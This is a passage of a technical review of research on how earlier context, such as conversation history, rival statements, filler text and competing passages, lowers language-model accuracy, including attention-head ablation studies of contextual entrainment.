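The database result is suspicious because five of the eight models answered either 45 or 46 of the 107 questions correctly when the task came over several messages. Models that differ so much elsewhere would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something about the conversations or the scoring limited them all. Some of the loss may therefore come from information that became unclear when the tasks were split up.

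Neutral clarification also lowered scores very unevenly. Across all models and subjects, it led to 147 fewer correct answers, and three models accounted for 83 of these on coding alone. Claude Sonnet 5's coding score fell from 88% to 58%. On database queries, clarification made no difference on average. The requirement discussed in the coding tasks was the function's name, and a program that got the name wrong would presumably fail its tests even if the rest of the code was correct.

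Rejected suggestions lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2% even when everything was in one message. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, accounted for about two-thirds of that drop. DeepSeek lost 1.4 points and Claude 2.2. The new errors in the longer conversations often contained the rejected value, which suggests either output competition or a failure to track what the user had decided, much like returning an outdated value from a list.

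### Removing the model's own replies

A multi-message conversation also contains the model's replies, some of which may be premature guesses. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested the effect of these replies by removing them and keeping every user message. The 48 tasks were arithmetic word problems, each given in four to nine pieces.

| Model | Correct with its own replies | Correct without them |
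|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

The difference for Llama was not statistically significant. Across all three models, 34 cases succeeded only without the replies and five succeeded only with them. Both versions contained the same information from the user, so the replies caused the loss, through either their content or the length they added.

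The format of the replies may explain part of these results. Each reply had to end with either a final number or a status line indicating that the model needed more information. After several turns, the history contained a series of these status lines, and the model could continue the pattern. Mistral tended to keep requesting more information at the last turn, when it had everything it needed. The results for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral held when badly formatted answers were excluded, but that check would not remove unnecessary requests for more information, which are correctly formatted. Repeating the experiment with the same replies but without the status lines would test this explanation.

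The problems came from *Lost in Conversation*, the collection that Chen and colleagues also used. Before running any model, Şenol excluded 17 of the 103 mathematics problems because they duplicated earlier inputs or seemed to change meaning when split. These exclusions strengthen the suspicion that splitting the tasks caused part of the 36.3-point loss. However, GPT-4o-mini scored 90% and Llama 96% without replies, which suggests that receiving a problem in pieces does not necessarily lower scores much by itself.

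Messages in real conversations depend less on each other than the parts of these problems do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2, different amounts of history from real chats and had them answer the later messages. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one based on the full conversation.

Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries worked best, and often led to better answers than keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange was often about as good as keeping everything. Removing all the replies lowered quality only modestly, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Quality fell a lot when the users' earlier messages were removed as well.

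Huang and colleagues also found errors that spread from one reply to the next. In one chat, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. When the prompt included the earlier reply, the model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. Its code was correct when that reply was left out.

These comparisons measure a judge's preferences rather than accuracy. Summaries also made the answers about 25% shorter, and the judge may simply have liked shorter answers. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the chat logs rather than the model under test. When Huang and colleagues used the model's own replies instead, removing them often made little difference to quality.

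### Replacing the history with a correct summary

Şenol also ran a much longer experiment, in which the model had to track something, such as the stock in several warehouses, for 100 turns. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. In one version, the prompt contained the full conversation, and accuracy fell within about 20 turns. In the other, a program replaced the conversation with an exact summary of the current state.

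| Model | Full history: turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Correct summary: turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions do not explain the fall. In conversations that used only easy questions, accuracy over the last 80 turns was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

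The summary removed early text, but it also made the task easier by supplying current totals. Suppose the question at turn 80 is how many crates a warehouse holds. With the full history, the model has to find every delivery and transfer and add them up, or rely on a total it gave earlier. With the summary, it reads the current total and applies one more event. If a model updated a total correctly 95% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, the total would have a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of being right after 20 updates and an 8% chance after 50. Such errors could therefore produce a collapse like this one without any interference from early text.

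The format changed as well. By turn 100, the full history was tens of thousands of tokens of conversation, while the summary was a few hundred tokens of orderly records and contained none of the model's earlier mistakes. Şenol acknowledges that the experiment made these changes together and had no version with only the user's messages. Testing a history in which a program had corrected every earlier reply would show how much of the loss came from the model's own errors. Adding the correct summary to the full history would show whether the old text did harm when the model no longer needed it.

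All three models are old, and the selection method favoured weaker ones. Şenol needed models that would get some questions wrong even in single turns, and a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on the hardest questions available. The collapse to about 10% is therefore not evidence about current frontier models, and testing those would require a harder version of the test.

### Starting a puzzle again

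Early text can also come from the model's own reasoning within a single answer. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AhaPro* with rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. They stopped two Qwen models after each had settled on an answer and then identified evidence against it. The model then continued with or without its earlier reasoning in the prompt. Both prompts included the picture, the task and a standard note describing the evidence and its conflict with the answer.

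| Outcome (reasoning kept → removed) | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Qwen 3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its wrong answer | 34 → 15 of 60 | 21 → 4 of 44 |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 6 → 11 of 60 | 5 → 7 of 44 |
| Gave up a right answer | 1 → 4 of 22 | 4 → 9 of 31 |

Removing the earlier reasoning stopped both models from repeating many of their wrong answers, and this effect was much too large to be chance. But they mostly gave different wrong answers instead. Qwen 3.7 Plus repeated its original mistake 19 fewer times and found the right answer only five more times. The rise in correct answers was not statistically significant for either model. The earlier reasoning was clearly not the only obstacle to solving these puzzles, and the models may often have lacked the necessary knowledge or visual skill.

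The earlier reasoning had also been useful on puzzles the models already had right. Across these puzzles and the ones they had wrong, the fresh start gave Qwen 3.7 Plus two more correct answers and Qwen 3.8 Max three fewer. These totals depend on the mix of puzzles, but they show that an experiment limited to wrong answers could exaggerate the benefit of removing history.

Since the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the earlier reasoning must have caused the models to keep so many of their wrong answers. It may have drawn attention away from the picture, made the words of the old answer more likely, or led the models to treat the puzzle as nearly solved. Guo and colleagues removed the content and length of the reasoning together, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

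## Retrieval tests that separate rival statements from length

Deleting a conversation removes both its length and its misleading content. A retrieval test can vary the two separately because the experimenter writes the evidence and all the text around it. The prompt also supplies the fact being tested, so a wrong answer can't come from the model not having learned that fact in training.

Much of the added text in these tests resembles the evidence, but only some of it consists of rival statements, which give a different answer to the same question. In the locker example, a second code for Mary would be a rival statement, but a code for John would not.

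### The latest value in a stream of updates

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for earlier information that disrupts recall of later information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard test of it for language models. The prompt names the keys to track, lists a stream of updates and then asks for the current value of each key. A short stream might be "blood pressure: 120; pulse: 80; blood pressure: 128; pulse: 76; blood pressure: 125". The correct answers are 125 and 76, and the outdated readings are the rival statements.

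In the main experiment, the stream contained 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", each with between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models available by May 2025. Accuracy fell log-linearly, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. The medium-sized and large models started with perfect scores. At 400 updates per key, the large ones still had fairly high accuracy, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero.

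Most wrong answers were outdated values of the right key. With few updates, they tended to be the value just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back, and at the highest update counts the models increasingly returned values that had never appeared in the prompt. General distraction would not make old values of the right key more likely than other wrong answers, so this pattern is better explained by interference from those old values.

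The perfect scores at low counts rule out the simplest version of attention competition, in which all the values of a key receive the same attention score. If that were the case, a model choosing among three values would be right only a third of the time. The models evidently use the order of the updates to some extent, but less reliably as updates accumulate. Accuracy also depends on how the updates are arranged, not only on the number of rivals. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in a strict order instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain count, which differed between models, and then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

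### Holding the length constant

Adding updates also lengthens the prompt. To control for this, Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied only how many of the keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when asked about two keys and less than 5% when asked about all 46. The stream was equally long in both cases, so its length alone can't explain the failure.

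The number of rivals per key can't explain it either, because each of the two keys still had at least 124 outdated values. The conditions differed in how many answers the model had to find and write in one response. The instructions also named the keys before the stream began, so the model could have encoded the updates differently depending on which keys it had to track.

A companion experiment provides better evidence about length. Wang and Sun removed the keys they did not ask about. With 125 updates per key, this cut the number of updates before a question about two keys from 5,750 to 250. Accuracy was about the same, so the 5,500 extra updates in the same format did little harm when they concerned other keys.

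Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining words together. With 20 updates per key and ten-word values, every model's accuracy fell below 40%. They attribute this to the same limited capacity, which they compare to human working memory. But the model also has more chances to make a copying error in a longer value. A model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would reproduce a ten-word value correctly about 35% of the time, even with no rivals in the prompt.

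### Telling the model to forget

Instructions to ignore the old values did little to improve accuracy. In one version, Wang and Sun told models, late in the stream, to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates per key, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Asking models to first work out which part of the text mattered did not help either, although they could correctly say that the answer was near the end.

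In the tests with one false sentence about a known fact, an instruction to use stored knowledge had a much larger effect on GPT-5.5 and Claude than an order to forget had in the retrieval tests. It gave the model a different source for its answer. After an order to forget, the latest value is still in the same text as its rivals, so the model still has to tell them apart.

Inserting a fake exchange worked better than giving the model an instruction. Wang and Sun interrupted the stream of updates with an invented user question about all the keys, an invented reply and a new user message announcing further updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45. All the rival statements were still in the prompt, so their presence alone did not determine the amount of interference. The exchange may have led the model to treat the old updates as part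 of a finished task, though it could equally have changed what the model attended to.

### Recalling the first value and the latest value

Retroactive interference is the reverse effect, in which later information disrupts recall of earlier information. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared the two effects by giving models the same stream and asking for either the first or the latest value of each key. They obtained complete results for 39 models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models and Claude Opus 4.5.

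With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 24.6% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all stream lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, by an average of 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps ($d=1.73$). Studies of people more often find the opposite, that new information disrupts old.

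However, the answers to one question may have been easier to find than the answers to the other. The stream apparently opened with one value for each of the 46 keys, so the first values all stood together in a block with no other values among them. In a long shuffled stream, the latest values would typically be scattered among outdated ones over about the last 200 updates. This difference in layout could explain part of the gap. A stream that also ended with one final update for each key would test that.

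The gap varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, so a strong model need not have much trouble with either. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. A model would score about 22.0 if it answered perfectly with three values per key and got nothing right with ten or more, and o4-mini also scored 22.0 on latest values. Problems with the format or length of the output may have contributed to such sudden drops, since in 42.5% of all errors on latest values the model gave no value. In another 56.1%, it gave an older value of the right key.

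Chattaraj and Raj attribute the failures to retrieve the latest values to "winner-take-all" attention, in which the model commits to either early or recent values. They base this on accuracy in long streams, which jumped from above 85% in some sessions to below 5% in others. They did not measure attention, and they describe the explanation as post hoc. Each session asked about many keys at once, so a single misreading of the question, or a pattern set by the first few answers, could also have made nearly all the answers in a session right or wrong.

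The two studies disagree about model size. Wang and Sun found that larger open models resisted proactive interference better. Size and context window together explained 26% of the differences between models, but the length of the context window had no significant effect. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the differences in recall of the first value but only 6% for the latest value, which was not statistically significant. Their size figures for closed models are estimates, and some are implausible, such as 2.5 trillion parameters for both GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Such errors can easily hide a real relationship, so the 6% result is weak evidence that size doesn't help.

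### Competing passages in prompts of equal length

Retrieved documents rarely contradict each other as directly as two values given for one key. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of passages that were related to a question but did not contain its answer. Two small open models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, received one passage with the answer and 19 others. In the hard version, the 19 were those a keyword search ranked highest. The easier version replaced 15 of them with low-ranked passages of the same length.

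| Model | Answer passage alone | 19 strong competitors | 4 strong and 15 weak competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. Replacing the 15 passages recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and a smaller share of Qwen's, and Qwen's gain could be due to chance. Both models improved more clearly on measures that gave credit for partial or longer answers. With passages of 80 words instead of 50, Qwen's exact-match score did not improve.

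The unrecovered loss may be due to the four strong competitors that remained in the easier version, rather than to length. A few strong competitors may be enough to cause most of the loss. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) filled prompts of a fixed 128,000 tokens with weak and strong competitors in varying proportions. In one set of tests on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the first 10% of the filler with strong competitors caused 58% of the accuracy loss that replacing all of it caused. Llama-3.1-8B and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next showed the same general pattern.

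Gao and colleagues also measured attention scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that gave the answer passage the highest scores. The passage's score exceeded that of strong competitors by about 2 to 3 and that of a repeated filler sentence by about 7 to 10. On average, each token of a strong competitor therefore received as much weight as 340 tokens of filler. If that ratio stayed constant, replacing 10% of the filler with strong competitors would increase the competing text's total weight 35-fold, and replacing the remaining 90% would increase it only another tenfold. This fits attention competition well, although they did not test whether the scores predicted which questions the model got wrong.

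Their filtering tests suggest that length matters too. One test began with 131,000 tokens, of which 20% were strong competitors and the rest random Wikipedia passages. Removing only random passages, down to 47,000 tokens, improved accuracy about as much as removing only strong competitors from a prompt that initially contained 80% strong competitors. The amount of strongly competing text stayed the same in the first test, so the random passages had been lowering accuracy.

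In another test, Gao and colleagues shortened the prompt while keeping the proportion of strong competitors constant, and accuracy again improved. They attribute this to length alone. But cutting such a prompt from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens also removes about four-fifths of the strong competitors, and attention share depends on their number as well as their proportion.

### Hidden filler and visible filler

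Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that length harms performance even without distraction. They split each task into the information needed to solve it and the final question, and put filler between the two. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems. Yet its accuracy on those problems was about 24 points lower than without the essays, so being able to copy the text was not enough to solve the problem.

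They then hid the filler from attention. The model could draw only on the information and the question, but the position numbers still counted the hidden tokens. Filler that receives no attention can't take any away from the evidence, so attention competition should disappear. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points with 30,000 hidden tokens:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
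| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Liu repeated the MMLU test on two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and also found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. He then used a retrieval task to add a control that the original experiment lacked. The prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers around that sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 points if the filler was hidden and did not fall if it was visible. Random words and a repeated sentence gave similar results, and accuracy across the three kinds of filler was 96% to 99% when the filler was visible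 and 48% to 54% when it was hidden.

A gap in positions differs from irrelevant text because a model never encounters such a gap in training. Suppose the evidence occupies positions 1 to 50 and the question begins at position 30,051. In an ordinary document, words fill the 30,000 positions between them, so a head that normally attends to the preceding few words can do so, and the hidden states in between build on one another as usual. When the filler is hidden, the first word of the question has no visible word within 30,000 positions. Attention scores depend partly on distance, and training has not prepared the model for a distance this large with nothing in between. Hiding the filler therefore removes irrelevant text as a possible cause of failure but introduces the gap as another.

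This undermines the hidden-filler test as a measure of length, but it does not show that length is harmless in every task. On MMLU, Liu compared visible and hidden filler only up to 4,096 tokens, with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text hidden and only 36.0% with visible blank space. The large losses at 30,000 hidden tokens could come from the gap in positions, from length or from both.

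Another of Du and colleagues' tests is closer to early context in the strict sense. They moved the filler to the start of the prompt, so that the information and question stood together at the end, and used blank space as the filler to minimise distraction. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral at 30,000 tokens. But thousands of consecutive spaces are unusual input, and Liu's blank-space result suggests that they can do far more harm than ordinary text of the same length.

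Larger closed models mostly lost less when Du and colleagues put 30,000 tokens of blank space between the information and the question. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its published figures for two other tasks are identical to each other, so the Claude results may contain errors.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) supports the view that neutral text does little harm. In prompts that contain many separate items to process, adding sentences such as "The sky is blue" increased the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens without substantially changing performance.

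Gao and colleagues' finding that random passages harm performance need not contradict Liu's finding. Wikipedia passages state facts, so they can compete with an answer more than random numbers do. Liu also tested neutral filler only in prompts without rival statements. When much of the model's attention is already on rival statements, losing a little more to ordinary text may change the answer.

### The cost of a rival

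Liu then replaced the neutral filler with sentences in the same form as the evidence. Each gave a code for one of 51 things, chosen at random, so some gave a different code for the river. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of these sentences, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%.

Liu measured the damage as the fall in the log-probability of the correct code, in nats, compared with a prompt that contained only the evidence and the question. A loss of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models lost 0.02 to 0.34 nats on average when no sentence gave the river another code, and 1.38 to 3.24 nats when at least one did. The second loss was 9 to 110 times the first, depending on the model, but it includes prompts with several rival statements. Liu gives a figure for exactly one rival only for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, where the loss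 rose from 0.03 to 1.37 nats.

Sentences that shared only the format had far less effect. Liu included up to five such sentences, none of which mentioned the river, and their number explained less than 0.3% of the differences in loss. Wang and Sun similarly found that updates to other keys did little harm.

However, adding a rival statement left the question with no identifiable right answer. Ghaffari and colleagues' test with copied sentences had the same problem. Even a perfect reader would have to split its probability equally among the evidence and the $r$ rivals, giving a loss of $\log(r+1)$ nats. The table compares this unavoidable loss with the loss that Liu measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

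| Rivals | Measured loss (nats) | Loss of a perfect reader (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half of the measured loss was therefore unavoidable. Overconfidence could account for much of the rest. A model that had no way of knowing which of two codes was right, but gave one a probability of 90% and the other 10%, would lose 1.20 nats on average. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rivals, and even a perfect reader would have guessed correctly about 2% of the time, so the low accuracy in those prompts is not evidence that the model failed to use information it had. Wang and Sun's test avoids this problem because it asks for the latest value, which the order of the updates identifies.

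### Attention share as a predictor of failure

Liu also measured whether the evidence lost attention when the model failed. For each set-up, he gave the model only the evidence and the question, and picked the eight heads that paid the most attention to the evidence. He then measured the share of attention from the last token of the question that these heads gave to the evidence in the longer prompts. Across the five models, their average share was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short prompts and between 0.17 and 0.31 in prompts with competing sentences.

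Liu predicted the loss from $\log(1/a)$, where $a$ is the attention share. If the probability of the right code were proportional to $a$, halving the share would halve the probability and add 0.69 nats to the loss. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fitted line was 2.2 times as steep, so halving the share was associated with an increase in loss of about 1.5 nats. However, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply, so the relation was not linear in $\log(1/a)$ throughout.

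Across 126,473 trials on the five models, $\log(1/a)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Adding the number of rivals to the attention share as a predictor raised the explained variance by at most four percentage points. These results match the predictions of attention competition, and they link attention to failure on individual trials, which the accuracy tests cannot do.

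The comparison with length is somewhat uneven because the main analysis used only three lengths, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and a factor that varies so little can't explain much of the variance. In a further analysis of two models at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention share explained about a third of the variance and length explained 2% to 3%. That range is also only fourfold, so the high accuracy with visible neutral filler is stronger evidence that length did little harm in this task.

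When the prompt contained no rival, attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, although the losses were small and left little to explain. Most of its predictive power therefore comes from prompts with rivals, where the question was ambiguous. A rival takes attention and also makes the right answer impossible to identify, so attention and accuracy would fall together even if the lost attention did no harm. Repeating the measurement with a question that has one right answer, such as what the latest code for the river is, would remove this problem.

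Liu did not intervene on attention, so the result is a correlation. The choice of heads adds some uncertainty, because a head that attends strongly to the only code in a short prompt may respond to codes in general and contribute little to choosing among several. All the attention measurements come from one synthetic task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how frontier models fail.

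### Rivals before and after the evidence

Liu placed the evidence at a random depth in the prompt, so on average about half of the rivals came after it. Gao and colleagues also shuffled their passages. These results concern competing text anywhere in the prompt, so they can't show that early text suppresses an answer more than later text does. In Wang and Sun's test, every rival came before the correct value, but they didn't test the same rivals placed after it.

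Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a whole task, an arithmetic problem from GSM8K, either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. They filled the rest with other problems or ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy in 8,000-token prompts. The filler in these prompts was other problems, with worked solutions for Qwen2.5-7B and without answers for the newer models.

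| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle | In the middle, with a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 94% |

The filler did little harm when it all came before the problem, even though it consisted of similar problems. With worked solutions as filler and the problem last, all nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored at least 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The problems were also easy, and the olympiad problems that Rodionov and colleagues placed after Shakespeare's plays are a harder test of whether early text damages reasoning.

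The large losses occurred when other problems followed the one the model was supposed to solve. Among the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches would occur by chance, because the answers are often small whole numbers, but the difference suggests that the models often solved the wrong problem. Repeating the target problem in the middle raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy only from 68% to 72%, while repeating it at the end raised accuracy to 96%. The prompt with the copy at the end still contained nearly all the competing text, but all of it came before the final statement of the problem.

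## Interventions on attention heads

Researchers measure contextual entrainment by comparing a word's log-probability with and without a context. For example, the context $c$ might be "Paris is part of France", the question $q$ "Which country is Tokyo in?" and the word $w$ "France". The size of the effect is

$$\Delta(w)=\log P(w\mid c,q)-\log P(w\mid q)$$

A value of 2 means that the context made the word about 7.4 times as likely, as when "France" rises from 0.1% to 0.74%.

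In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B. They put a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word before each question. In every model, words from the context became more likely as answers. Their probabilities, typically between 0.001% and 0.1% without the context, could rise 10- to 100-fold. Even the word "Promotion" became a more likely answer to a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, an increase that similarity of meaning can't explain.

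Meaning still affects the size of the effect. "Japan is in Africa" boosted "Africa" as an answer to a question about Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" boosted "Asia".

The correct answer's own logit changed much less. Unrelated facts and random words lowered it slightly in four of the five models, but a related fact could raise it. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's primary language came before the prompt, it favoured "Spanish".

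### Switching off heads

In Liu's retrieval tests, low attention on the evidence was associated with wrong answers, but the tests could not show whether one caused the other. An experimenter can test this by changing the model while keeping the prompt the same.

The simplest intervention is ablation. The experimenter runs the prompt normally and records the logits, then runs it again with the output of one or more heads set to zero. Later layers use the altered hidden states. Suppose "France" has a logit of 12 and "Japan" 13 in the normal run, and ablating one head lowers "France" to 8 but leaves "Japan" at 13. On this prompt, that head was adding 4 to the logit of "France", either directly or through later layers. Measuring attention can't establish this, because a head may attend to a passage without affecting the answer.

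Ablation can mislead too. A head may never output zero in normal use, so removing almost any heads can damage the model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads gives a rough estimate of how much of the change comes from this damage. Other heads may also compensate for the removed head, which would hide what it normally does. Ablation also removes a head's whole output, so it can't show whether the head harmed performance by copying from the passage or by attending to the passage instead of the question.

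Testing heads one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, far too many to try every combination. Niu and colleagues therefore used a learned mask. They gave each head a switch controlled by an adjustable number and kept the model's own weights fixed. At each training step, the software adds random noise to these numbers, uses a threshold to decide which heads to switch off, and runs the model. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce

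$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{distractor}}-\ell_{\text{correct}}+\lambda s$$

where the first two terms are the logits of the word from the context and of the correct answer, $s$ is the expected share of heads switched off, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. An on/off switch has no slope for the software to follow, so it uses a smooth version of the switch to calculate the adjustments. The result is a list of heads to remove. Niu and colleagues learned a separate mask for each relation, such as countries and their capitals, and tested it on examples they had not used for training.

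### Heads that copy from the context

For capitals, the mask removed 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table gives the average logits in Llama-3.1-8B, without and with a statement about another country before the question.

| Model | Correct capital | Capital named in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 19.51 → 20.68 | 8.75 → 12.99 |
| Without the 36 heads | 19.49 → 21.21 | 7.87 → 8.01 |

The context raised the wrong capital's logit by 4.2 in the intact model and by only 0.1 without the heads. The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the context narrowed its lead without causing errors.

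Some prompts brought the model closer to an error. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the logit for Abuja as the capital of Nigeria was 0.86 higher than the logit for Berlin, which is odds of about 2.4 to 1. Removing the heads widened the gap to 7.54, or about 1,900 to 1.

These results are a clear case of output competition. With the context, support for the correct capital rose by 1.2, but support for the wrong capital rose more. If the context had drawn attention away from the question, the correct answer should normally have lost support. The model also stores the fact in its weights, so the prompt contains no evidence that could lose attention to the context, although the model still has to attend to the question.

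Entrainment doesn't require starved attention, but the two can occur together. Starved attention may explain the small loss of support for the correct answer after unrelated facts and random words.

Removing the 36 heads had little effect on other tasks Niu and colleagues tried. Scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about three points. Recall of other facts also seemed unharmed, but those published scores probably contain an error, because for all 15 relations the altered model scores exactly the same whether the correct answer must be among its top three words or its top ten.

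### Copying a whole sentence

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure from single words to sentences by averaging the change in log-probability over a sentence's tokens. They found entrainment across 26 open models from seven families. "Paris is part of France" became a more likely reply to the question about Tokyo, which it doesn't answer.

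The experiments tested head masks on six models, the base and assistant versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The training objective also penalised changes to the model's output when no context was given. Each of 16 relations had its own learned mask, and the heads that appeared in at least eight of these masks formed a shared set, which contained 2% to 4% of a model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models.

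| Heads removed | Entrainment per token | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | down 4.1 points | down 1.8 points |
| Shared set | 1.11 | down 2.3 points | up 3.8 points |
| Separate mask for each relation | 0.05 | down 6.8 points | up 1.4 points |

The random sets were the same size as the shared set, so general disturbance can't explain the shared set's benefit. Accuracy with context rose by 1.5 to 7.9 points on five of the six models. Without context, accuracy dropped mainly in the base models.

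The separate masks removed nearly all the entrainment but restored only 1.4 of the 16.8 points of accuracy lost when the context was added. They also damaged the model, lowering its accuracy without context by 6.8 points. If the damage was just as large with the context present, it would have hidden an equal gain. The masks would then have recovered about 8 points, and about half of the original loss would still need another explanation.

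The base version of Gemma shows most clearly that reducing copying need not restore accuracy. Adding one true statement about a different subject cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%. Removing the shared heads roughly halved its entrainment, from 2.42 to 1.26, but accuracy only rose to 9.3%. Copying that statement was evidently not the main reason for the failures. As a base model, it might have continued writing similar statements instead of answering the question, which would mean the added statement had changed how it interpreted the task.

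Entrainment was almost identical in the base and assistant versions of Llama, at 2.11 and 2.14. In a separate accuracy test, a true statement about another subject lowered the base model's accuracy by 34.7 points and the assistant's by only 6.2. A false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered their accuracy by 57.0 and 23.9 points, respectively. Training as an assistant seems to have made the model's answers more resistant to such statements without reducing its tendency to copy.

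### Copying in larger models

Liu and Chu also compared 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For this comparison, they added survey questions about people's values, with an opinion on another topic as the context. Entrainment declined with model size, falling in the Qwen3 family from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Entrainment by true statements about facts also declined as models got larger, but entrainment by false statements rose slightly.

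Over the same range, the context increasingly affected answers it did not contain. In the Qwen3 models, its effect on a supportive answer to the survey question rose from 0.06 to 0.27. Liu and Chu call this distraction, but the shift is upward and does not measure a loss of accuracy. They suggest that larger models pick up more of the context's topic and style, while smaller ones rely more on repeating its words. For example, a first-person opinion might make any other first-person opinion more likely.

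Counting only copied words could therefore underestimate how much early text influences a larger model. Liu and Chu did not apply the masks to models above 9 billion parameters, so their masking experiments can't establish whether the mechanism also changes.

### One set of heads for many relations

Niu and colleagues found between 30 and 110 heads for each relation and concluded that the sets were task-specific. That would make a general remedy difficult, since each kind of question would need its own mask. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested how well masks transfer between 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B.

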